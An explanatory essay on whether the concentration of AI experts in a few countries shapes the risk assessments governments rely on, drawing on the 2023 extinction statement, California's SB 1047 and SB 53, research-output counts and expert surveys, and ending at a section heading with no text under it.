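# The Geographic Concentration of AI Expertise and Its Effect on Global Assessments of AI Risk

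## How expert judgments of AI risk reach governments, and why location might matter

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) need some idea of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. A judgment on these points is called a risk assessment. The most influential AI risk assessments come from researchers and company staff in a few countries, mainly the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and parts of Europe. They mostly concern general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier AI.

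Governments outside the few places where AI experts are concentrated also use those experts' assessments, directly or through international reports. One worry is that the assessments reflect the outlook of those places, so that harms that trouble people in California or London are addressed before harms that trouble people in Lagos or Jakarta. The usual answer is that a dangerous technology is dangerous everywhere, regardless of who first notices the danger.

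### One sentence and its route into law

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement includes no probability and does not explain how extinction would happen. The organisers kept it short to open a discussion and to let people who took the most severe risks seriously see how many others did.

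The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI had over 300 signatories on its first day, according to Fortune (2023). The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) puts four of them at the top: the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Of the first 50 people on the list, 41 worked in the United States, Britain or Canada, five in China, and one each in Russia, Austria, Taiwan and France. None worked in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The list appears to start with its best-known names, so the signatories as a whole may be spread differently, but politicians went on to repeat these names.

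About two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told reporters that the alarm over AI was "loudest from the developers who designed it" (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). He announced plans for an advisory body on AI, a forerunner of the 40-member scientific panel that the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, read the sentence to the European Parliament word for word (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, 2023). She urged members to adopt the EU's AI Act quickly and called for a global panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the sentence on 26 October (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023), a week before he hosted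 the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He announced an AI Safety Institute and, like von der Leyen, proposed an expert panel modeled on the IPCC. That proposal led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs.

In California, the sentence was used to support a bill. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, of 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, assess the risk of catastrophe and keep the ability to shut a model down. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the sentence in its analysis of the bill, listed Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Hassabis among the signatories, and concluded that although the future was unclear, "the need to respond to these potential harms now is evident". Outside groups can sponsor bills in California, and one sponsor of SB 1047 was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund,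 the advocacy arm of the organisation that had published the sentence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) later opened its own analysis, *SB 1047*, with a different statement, a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain it.

Industry associations fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened an expert working group, whose final report of June 2025 became the basis of a much narrower bill, SB 53, according to the same Assembly committee's *SB 53* (2025). It became law that September. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as concerns. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously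 injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The law thus replaced the original warning about extinction with a threshold that a regulator can apply. New York enacted its own law in December 2025, which the New York State Senate justified in *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) by citing a growing consensus among experts.

### Why governments ask for opinions

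Some AI harms, such as fraud and biased hiring decisions, happen often enough for people to count them, as insurers count past crashes to price car insurance. Existential risk, which covers human extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's power over its future, has no past cases to count.

Experts therefore argue from indirect evidence, such as laboratory tests and trends in what models can do. Wiener's case for SB 1047, which the Senate committee reproduced, relied on such evidence. Safety tests suggested that the models of 2024 did not yet have hazardous capabilities, but they showed warning signs that much larger models might. Lawmakers have to extrapolate from these tests, but Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of engineering, remarked in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that extrapolation often yields results no better than random.

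When experts put numbers on AI risk, they are expressing how strongly they believe something, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. In September 2026, Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Hinton has given 10% to 20%. Axios noted that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Members of the public heard it as they would an aircraft maker announcing a one-in-ten chance of disaster, and within days a US senator was arranging a briefing for colleagues.

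When there is plenty of data on how often an event occurs, it hardly matters who estimates its risk. There is little such data on AI risk, so an estimate depends more on the expert's training, their colleagues and the cases they remember. These vary with place, so location might matter.

### Epistemic communities

Political scientists have a term for expert networks that shape policy. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

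1. values, which give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about what produces a problem and how possible policies would change the outcome;
3. notions of validity, that is, common criteria for weighing evidence;
4. a policy enterprise, meaning a set of problems to which they apply their skills, presumably in the conviction that people will be better off for it.

Doctors and engineers who campaign for compulsory seat belts, for example, think that saving lives justifies a small loss of freedom. They believe that a belt saves lives by holding the body in place during a crash. They settle disputes with crash tests and hospital records, and they all want the same law. A belt manufacturer who lobbies for that law to sell belts shares their policy aim but not their reasons, and so is not part of their community.

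The people behind the 2023 sentence partly fit the definition. Researchers who specialise in AI safety come close, since they give great weight to avoiding extinction, believe that more capable systems may escape control, accept model tests and arguments from trends as evidence, and press for testing and disclosure. The signatories as a whole are a looser group that includes a US congressman, a climate scientist, Bill Gates and the heads of companies that sell AI. Signing a 22-word sentence does not show that they agree about causes or evidence. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticises research on the concept for focusing too narrowly on scientists. The criticism applies to AI, where company staff, lawyers and campaigners provide much of the advice.

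In Haas's account, such networks gain influence when leaders do not understand a problem well enough to tell where their country's interest lies, and so turn to specialists. Often leaders ask only after a shock, which experts can cause themselves by publishing something alarming. The specialists then either tell leaders what the country's interest is or point out the features of the problem from which leaders can work it out. As members of the network gain positions in ministries and international secretariats, their outlook becomes part of those institutions. A state that they have persuaded may go on to persuade others. Much of this happened in Britain in 2023. Sunak announced a permanent institute, said that the government had recruited some of the most respected figures in AI, and took the subject to a summit of other governments.

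Haas acknowledges that how far states follow expert networks depends on the distribution of power among those states, and that politics tends to decide when experts split into camps. He also notes that organisation theorists expect leaders to defer to anyone who offers credible technical advice, while other political scientists expect them to listen only to advice that serves ends they already have. Von der Leyen's speech fits the second, more sceptical expectation, since her Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before the statement existed. Sunak is harder to place because he presented the institute both as a response to danger and as a way to attract jobs and investment. Quoting experts shows that their judgment reached a politician, but not that it changed a decision.

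### Three meanings of "concentrated"

The experts at the top of the 2023 list work in only a few places. Where experts work largely determines which officials they meet, whose laws bind their employers and which national rivalries colour the discussion. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) observe that the centres of AI research are in the places whose governments moved first on AI rules and now lead international cooperation on them. If they are right, a country without such a centre will usually receive expert judgments second-hand, after another government has acted on them.

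Expertise can also be concentrated by origin and training, if most experts grew up in a few countries or studied at a few universities. Where they work now is a poor guide to this. Dawn Song, a signatory who teaches at Berkeley, earned her first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a signatory who teaches at Tsinghua, earned his doctorate in Washington, D.C. Song adds variety to an American panel if upbringing shapes a person's judgment of risk, and Zhang adds less to an international panel than his workplace suggests if graduate school shapes it.

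Finally, experts may draw their evidence from few places, even when they come from many. They may read mainly English-language papers, test models mainly in English and hear mainly of incidents that reached the English-language press. Guterres touched on this problem in June 2023, when he asked technology platforms to end double standards that let hate speech flourish in some languages and countries while they prevent it better in others. An expert who sees data only from languages where platforms moderate well will underrate the harm, whatever that expert's nationality. Agreement among 300 people is also less informative if they rely on the same studies, because they can all repeat the same mistake. Appointing panel members from more countries could therefore leave the panel's evidence as narrow as before.

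### The three claims

The suspicion that geography distorts what governments hear about AI risk rests on three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- Expertise is concentrated. Counts of people, institutions and sources can test this, provided that the counter says which meaning of the word is at stake.
- Experts in different places judge differently. Testing this takes surveys and close comparison of what experts write, and the comparison has to separate place from profession. Differences within one country can be wide. When Sunak spoke, Computer Weekly, in *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, reported experts who thought that he gave speculative catastrophe too much attention and existing harms too little, and Tarassenko raised his doubts from Oxford, a short train ride from the hall.
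- The difference changes what policy is told. This requires a look at official documents and advisory bodies, to see whether a view common among experts in one region and rare in another is missing from the advice.

Experts who are concentrated in a few places can still judge risk accurately, just as seismologists who all worked in Japan could correctly describe an earthquake in Chile. Experts in different places can also disagree without influencing each other's governments, as would happen if those in Beijing and Boston disagreed sharply but the Chinese and US governments each listened only to their own experts.

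### The case that location does not matter

Many people who work on AI risk would reject the suspicion, and they have good arguments. If a model can help an amateur build a biological weapon, it can do so in any country, and the resulting epidemic will cross borders. Sunak made a similar point when he said that "AI does not respect borders". Whether the model has that ability is a question of fact, and the tester's nationality doesn't change the answer.

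People who work close to the technology also know things that nobody else does. Kerry and colleagues note that, at least until the end of 2024, only a few nations and large companies had the money and data to build the leading models. People with first-hand experience of such models therefore lived in a few places, and a panel with equal numbers from every region would leave many of them out. The employees whose letter the Assembly committee quoted in 2024 complained that companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about the risks. If they are right, insiders are the people a government most needs to hear from. Insiders' warnings also seem to go against their own interest, since manufacturers normally play down the dangers of their products. Sunak used this argument too, saying that when the biggest developers warn of such risks, leaders have a responsibility to take them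 seriously.

The argument from commercial interest is the weakest of these. Axios reported that some observers saw Hubinger's 10% as marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Sunak cited the developers' warnings, but a few sentences later he said that governments should not rely on companies "marking their own homework".

The argument from knowledge holds for part of a risk assessment. Engineers who build a model are the best judges of what it can do, but the likelihood and severity of a harm also depend on the hospitals, police forces, election authorities and languages in the place where the model is used. A developer in San Francisco has no special knowledge of those in Nairobi. This objection is strongest for harms that depend on local institutions and weakest for extinction, which would affect every country.

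The one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk signed in 2023 claimed that AI might cause human extinction and that preventing this should be a global priority. Experience of building models counts for a great deal in assessing the first claim, but the second is a judgment about what the world should attend to first. UN Secretary-General António Guterres accepted the warning but disputed how it ranked against other problems. He told reporters that it must not distract from the hatred and lies online that he said were already fuelling conflict and death.

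## Where AI researchers, laboratories and safety specialists work

AI expertise looks more concentrated by some measures than by others. The United States is far ahead of every other country in computing power and private investment, and leads China by a smaller margin in models and safety research. China now has more authors than the United States at the most prestigious AI conference.

### Models and computing power

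American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026). The United States and China together produced 88% of the total.

The best-known list of notable models comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose staff pick models that advanced the state of the art, were historically important or attracted many citations. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by the Stanford University institute HAI, counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones in a February copy of that list. South Korea came third with five, and Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. The panel's totals are higher, probably because Epoch AI keeps adding models, but the ratio of American to Chinese models is almost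 the same in both counts.

Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution there. This is a rough guide to where engineers work. Britain has only one model in the count, for example, even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

The American lead is much larger in computing power. According to the United Nations panel, 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known clusters of linked AI chips is in the United States, 15% is in China and 10% is elsewhere. These figures may be incomplete because companies and governments do not disclose every cluster. Researchers can also rent capacity abroad, so the figures are a better guide to where the machines are than to where their users are.

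Private firms built 91% of the notable models of 2025. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba built 42 of the 95 in Stanford HAI's copy of the list of these models. According to the UN panel, government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share.

### Researchers by workplace and by first degree

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so studies of talent usually sample the authors at one leading conference. They commonly choose NeurIPS, which received more than 21,000 papers in 2025 and accepted about a quarter of them. MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank of the Paulson Institute, took 675 authors from the 2019 conference and recorded where each had earned a first degree, gone to graduate school and found work. Its *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) did the same for 2022. The Economist applied the method to a random sample of 600 papers from December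 2025, with almost 4,000 authors.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 32% |
| Working in China | 11% | 37% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 12% |
| First degree from China | 29% | about 50% |

In 2019 the United States led by more than five to one when authors were counted by workplace, but China led when they were counted by where they took their first degree. In 2022 the United States still led by workplace, with 42% to China's 28%. By 2025 China led on both measures, narrowly by workplace and by about four to one by first degree.

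Migration explains the difference between the measures. In 2025, about 35% of authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, and about as many had one from the United States. Those institutions employed 32% of all authors, so roughly one author in nine had taken a first degree in China and worked in the United States. In 2019, 11% of authors at American institutions had a first degree from India, and another 11% had one from Europe.

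Most of the Chinese-educated researchers who were in the United States in 2019 have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced the 100 such researchers in MacroPolo's original sample and found 87 still at American institutions. Ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three to other countries.

Younger researchers are less likely to leave China. In 2019, about a third of authors with a Chinese first degree worked in China, and by 2025, 68% did. The Hoover Institution (2026) examined the 356 people credited on seven main papers from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that over half had never had an affiliation outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China. American laboratories tend to employ people from several educational systems, while a leading Chinese laboratory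 may consist largely of people trained only in China. If training shapes how people judge risk, the two groups' views of risk could grow less alike as fewer Chinese students go abroad.

The Economist acknowledged that NeurIPS is an imperfect sample. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and Chinese companies publish more openly than the American laboratories where much of the leading talent works. NeurIPS papers therefore probably overstate China's share of the people who have worked with the most capable models. The Economist also found that 15% of the 483 people OpenAI credited for GPT-5, who included marketing and design staff, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. By contrast, a leaked staff list for Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory described half of its researchers as being from China.

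Country rankings in other data sets depend on which countries are covered and whether the counts are adjusted for population. Stanford HAI reports that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, with about 220,000 authors and inventors in 2025, compared with some 50,000 in India, 49,000 in Germany and 34,000 in Britain, but its data supplier, Zeki, does not cover China. The Economist, citing the data firm Digital Science, reports that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Relative to population, Switzerland and Singapore each have about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States.

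Sub-Saharan Africa produced only 0.8% of the world's computer science publications on AI in 2024, and Latin America and the Caribbean produced 1.2%. Stanford HAI could not assign 37% of the publications to any region. Distributing those in proportion to the known shares would raise the two regions to only about 1.3% and 1.9%.

### People who study safety and risk

A small share of AI researchers study the technology's dangers. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a machine learning model to identify articles on AI safety and counts them by country. An article counts once for each country where any of its authors has an employer. The "highly cited" column below covers the most-cited 10% of articles from each year.

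| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all safety articles | Share of highly cited ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 4% |

Many articles lack information about their authors' employers, which lowers every country's share. The ratio between two countries is more reliable if the gaps affect both about equally. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found American authors on 36% of highly cited AI articles and Chinese authors on 31%, a ratio of about 1.2 to one. In safety research, the ratio was 2.9 to one in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (April 2024), 2.4 to one in the next edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, and 1.8 to one in the newest figures. These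 counts cover different years, and ETO calls its numbers estimates, but in every edition the American lead over China is larger in safety research than in AI research in general. The difference is shrinking because Chinese output on safety grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, while American output grew by 66%.

ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, and it warns readers to interpret its Chinese figures with special care. Excluding other articles probably lowers China's total, but it also affects the figures for AI as a whole. It would therefore explain the contrast only if Chinese safety researchers published in Chinese more often than other Chinese AI researchers.

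Among the first 50 signatories of the statement on extinction risk that politicians quoted in 2023, people working in the United States, Britain or Canada outnumbered those working in China by eight to one. The same three countries have a much smaller lead over China in the count of safety articles, at most 2.3 to one. However, many of the signatories were not safety specialists, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

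Seven of the ten organisations that publish the most safety research are American, two have their headquarters in Beijing and one is in Munich. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh leads with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Stanford and Berkeley, both near San Francisco, are also among the ten. No British organisation is on the list, although Oxford made the top ten for highly cited work in an earlier edition.

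This ranking depends on ETO's very broad definition, which includes AI security and related concerns. An engineer who makes image recognition harder to fool may count just as much as someone who studies loss of control. The alternative is to count the staff of organisations devoted to AI safety. That method favours the San Francisco Bay Area and London, which have many such organisations, including the Center for AI Safety and the British government's AI institute. It easily misses university groups, especially Chinese ones, that work on the same problems under another name. Neither method counts exactly the people whose advice governments take.

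The data on research into fairness, privacy and other existing harms are more mixed. Stanford HAI uses keywords to find papers on "responsible AI", a category that also includes safety and security, at six leading conferences. It found 788 American and 322 Chinese papers in 2024, and 394 American and 812 Chinese papers in 2025. The direction of the change fits the NeurIPS data, but the American total halved while the overall number of papers grew by 19%. Researchers do not move between countries that fast, so part of the change may come from how the index collects or classifies papers.

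Research on bias in AI is more concentrated in the United States than safety research is. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted 389 papers with authors in the United States, 79 in Britain, 60 each in China and Germany, and 25 in India, the largest contributor among underrepresented regions. The United States had more than six times as many papers as China. If a government turned from speculative catastrophe to existing harms, as Sunak's critics wanted in 2023, and relied on published research on bias, it would hear from an even more American group of experts.

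*AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025), which sorted publications by type of AI system, found a similar order in work on AI governance, with the United States first, followed by China, Britain and Australia. The numbers are small. On predictive policing, the United States and England tied for first with seven publications each, so two or three more papers from another country could change the ranking.

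### Where the money comes from

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to Stanford index figures reported by The Next Web (2026). California received $218 billion, about three-quarters of the American total. These figures cover all kinds of AI and do not show how much went to safety.

Companies do a good deal of AI safety research themselves. Of the ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's count, six are American, three are Chinese and one, Robert Bosch, is German. Microsoft published 326 articles and Tencent, the leading Chinese company, published 162. Safety teams at these companies depend on the same revenue and investors as the products they examine.

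Private investment figures leave out the philanthropic grants that support many safety nonprofits and the government money that pays for public research institutes. State money probably matters more in China, where government institutions produced 25% of AI publications in 2024, than in the United States, where industry produced about the same share. The 23-to-one ratio in private investment therefore exaggerates the difference in what the two countries can spend on studying risk.

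### What a workplace does not reveal

All these counts assign people to countries by rules that don't consider their opinions. ETO's *Documentation* gives the example of an imaginary Professor Smith, born and raised in Chicago, who moves from the University of Texas to the University of Tokyo. After the move, Smith's articles count for Japan. Counting by first degree would fix this case but cause similar problems. For example, a researcher who left China at 22 and has spent 20 years in California would count as Chinese.

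Yang Zhilin's career shows how national counts of AI researchers depend on the measure used. Yang earned a first degree at Tsinghua in 2015 and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. That return moved Yang from the American total to the Chinese one in counts by workplace, but counts by first degree had always placed Yang in the Chinese total. Neither kind of count includes Yang's view on whether loss of control is likely.

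Counts of authors by country also give every author equal weight, whereas governments listen to a few prominent people. Nor do these counts measure how much researchers' views differ. People who already worry about AI are more likely to apply for jobs on a safety team, and the team then hires those who share its idea of the problem, so its members may agree closely even if they come from a dozen countries. Two professors in the same department may disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

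## Worldwide surveys of AI experts: who answers, and how much an unbalanced panel matters

Counts of authors and laboratories show where AI experts work, but not how they judge risk. Since 2023, several organisations have surveyed AI experts in dozens of countries about their views on risk. Most of the answers come from North America and Europe, so a better-balanced group might answer differently. In the one survey whose published figures allow a calculation, giving Asia a much larger share could lower the estimates by about a third at most. Changing the wording of a question can change the answers by more than that.

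### Where the respondents come from

People who have published are the easiest experts to find. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed them repeatedly since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the October 2023 survey. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered most of them $50 to take part. They received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

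In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed a wider pool of people, those with AI papers in a large online repository. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited 99,516 of them at random and analysed 4,260 responses. They give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts every survey that somebody started, while the analysed responses amount to 4.3% of the invitations.

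The UCL respondents worked in 92 countries, but a quarter were in the United States, 11% in Britain and 29% in the European Union. Another 714 worked in low- and middle-income countries. China and India accounted for 60% of those, leaving about 285 people across the other 45 countries, an average of roughly six per country. Only 8% of all respondents worked in China, far below its share of NeurIPS authors. The questionnaire was only in English, which may have deterred some Chinese researchers.

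Unlike these two surveys, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) singled out people who study risk, recruiting them through professional contacts. It reports a Delphi study run from September to November 2025, in which experts answered over several rounds, saw each other's anonymous answers and could revise their own. The researchers invited conference attendees and authors from their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, and let people put themselves forward through a public form. Participants needed at least two years of relevant professional experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

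The study's 272 experts came from 37 countries. Saeri and colleagues give a region for 211 of them: 91 in North America, 76 in Europe, 17 in Asia, 15 in Oceania, six in the Middle East, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, two in Africa and one elsewhere. Oceania has almost as many experts as Asia, probably because the researchers recruited through their contacts and three of the five core researchers have posts at the University of Queensland in Australia.

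The United Nations had shown a year earlier that organisers can reach more regions if they set out to. In May 2024 the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy polled experts for the UN's advisory body on AI. According to the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the office began with its own and the body's networks, then kept inviting people from regions that discussions of AI often leave out. In under two weeks it received 348 responses from people of 68 nationalities.

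| Region | Delphi study, 2025 | UN poll, 2024, by residence |
|---|---|---|
| North America, Europe and Oceania | 86% | 60% |
| Asia and the Middle East | 11% | 16% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1% | 8% |
| Africa | 1% | 17% |

The rows do not match exactly because the UN counts Israel and Türkiye with the Western countries. The UN poll represented Africa and Latin America much better than the Delphi study did, but Asia only a little better. It had 72 American respondents and 14 Chinese ones. Of the respondents who lived in Western countries, 38 were nationals of countries in other regions, and the Western group's share falls from 57% by residence to 50% by nationality.

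The UN's invitation list grew by referral, so its poll has no known population. In a survey of everyone who published at a given conference, the organisers can check whether the people who answered resemble those who did not. The 67 African nationals in the UN poll are more informative than the Delphi study's two African experts, but nobody can say how well they represent African experts in general.

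### What the experts said

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues covered 24 risks from a repository of AI risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Experts rated only the risks on which they claimed relevant knowledge. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equally grave harm to democracy or privacy. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies add no new AI safeguards, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. In later rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings, read the written reasons and could change their own answers.

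Without new safeguards, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or the ability to design weapons (21.5%), and for people's use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). Pragmatic measures lowered the figure for every risk, but it stayed above 10% for five and at 5% or more for all 24. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and the 24 figures cannot be added up to get it, because the same event could count under several risks.

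O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked researchers which one thing about AI worried them most, rather than asking for probabilities, and sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of the answers fell under existential risk. The team presents these results as a corrective to AI safety's emphasis on long-term, speculative dangers.

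That 3.4% depends partly on how the team divided the categories. Adding the separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) brings the total to 12.0%, although the true share of people is probably lower because one answer could carry up to three codes. Karanam, the team's main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" and that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Even with this broader grouping, worries about how people use AI outnumber worries about AI escaping control by about two to one, since nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

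Respondents to the UN poll rated their concern about 14 kinds of harm over the next 18 months on a scale from 1 to 5. Western respondents were most concerned about damage to the integrity of information, and the others about the use of AI by states in armed conflict. Both groups were least concerned about unintended autonomous actions by AI systems and unintended interactions among them. The two groups differed by at most 0.35 of a point on any harm. Women and men differed by more, up to 0.63 of a point on human rights violations, and women were more concerned about all 14 harms. The Delphi panel was 68% male, so its results may depend as much on its balance of men and women as on its balance of regions.

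### The dispute over the extinction question

The best-known result from these surveys comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, so at least half of the respondents answered 5% or higher. In January 2024, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

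Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from several researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. Some questions told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and Dietterich argued that almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. O'Donovan and colleagues later argued that the survey treated researchers as if they had a special ability to foresee the future,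 which obscured how uncertain and divided they are.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the sample. AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, and she thought busy senior people were likely to ignore an emailed invitation. Including the ethics conferences would have brought in people with other concerns. It might also have made the sample more American, since American authors dominate published research on bias even more than they dominate research on safety.

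Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replied to the magazine that at least one survey should find out whether researchers take existential risk seriously. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a longer defence:

- The invitation spoke only of the future of AI progress, so people who worried about extinction had no special reason to accept it.
- About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which means that few people walked out when extinction came up.
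- Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.
- People who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. A more balanced response would therefore have raised the result slightly.

These points answer most of the suspicion that worried people responded in disproportionate numbers, but they do not rule out that people like Dietterich stayed away because they disliked the questions. AI Impacts estimates that around 15% of people looked at the questions and left without answering any, too few to shift the median much. The organisers also pointed out in reply that the UCL survey had a lower response rate and excluded a fifth of its completed questionnaires.

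AI Impacts concedes more about the wording. It accepts that researchers' predictions often change with the phrasing of the question, and that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to human extinction and how much to catastrophes in which people survive but lose power. The headlines about wiping out humanity therefore overstated what the respondents had said.

### Why wording can matter as much as the sample

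Existential risk has no past cases to count, so respondents have to make up a figure on the spot. Their answers therefore depend heavily on the question's examples, time limit and answer format. Grace and colleagues tested this by giving randomly selected groups different versions of the same question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the question.

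One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and its combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group was asked about every occupation instead of every task, and its combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later, although the two events are nearly the same. On the question about tasks, respondents who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. By comparison, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected the same milestone 11 years earlier than everyone else.

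The extinction questions show the same problem. Respondents gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment from any future AI advance, but 10% when the question specified a failure to control advanced AI as the cause. The group's answers are inconsistent, because a failure of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to picture, and therefore seem more likely.

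The answer format also affected the estimates. Grace and colleagues asked every respondent to divide 100% among outcomes of advanced AI ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction. The extremely bad category received 9% on average, compared with 16.2% when people were asked about extinction or disempowerment on its own. In an experiment outside the AI Impacts series, college graduates first saw the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that the effect would be nearly as large among AI researchers, but nobody has shown that it would be absent.

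The Delphi study's results also depend on its definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Forecasting tournaments that count only events with around 800 million deaths have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, a small fraction of the Delphi figures. The definition must explain much of this difference, but not all of it, because the tournaments also used different forecasters.

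Wherever someone has checked, differences between samples have been smaller than differences caused by question wording. In 2023 AI Impacts expanded its survey from two conferences to six conferences and journals, and people who had published at the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference between their British respondents and the rest. These checks are weak evidence about experts whom no survey reached, but they suggest that organisers who fix the sample and neglect the wording leave the larger problem unsolved.

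Wording also explains how two surveys of similar people, carried out less than a year apart, could produce opposite headlines. AI Impacts reported that the typical researcher saw at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome, while UCL reported that only 3% named existential risk as their top concern. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of disaster this century may still name false election videos when asked for one worry, if they believe AI is already flooding elections with them. A government that hears only one result will get a lopsided picture, whatever countries the respondents come from.

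### How many independent opinions a panel contains

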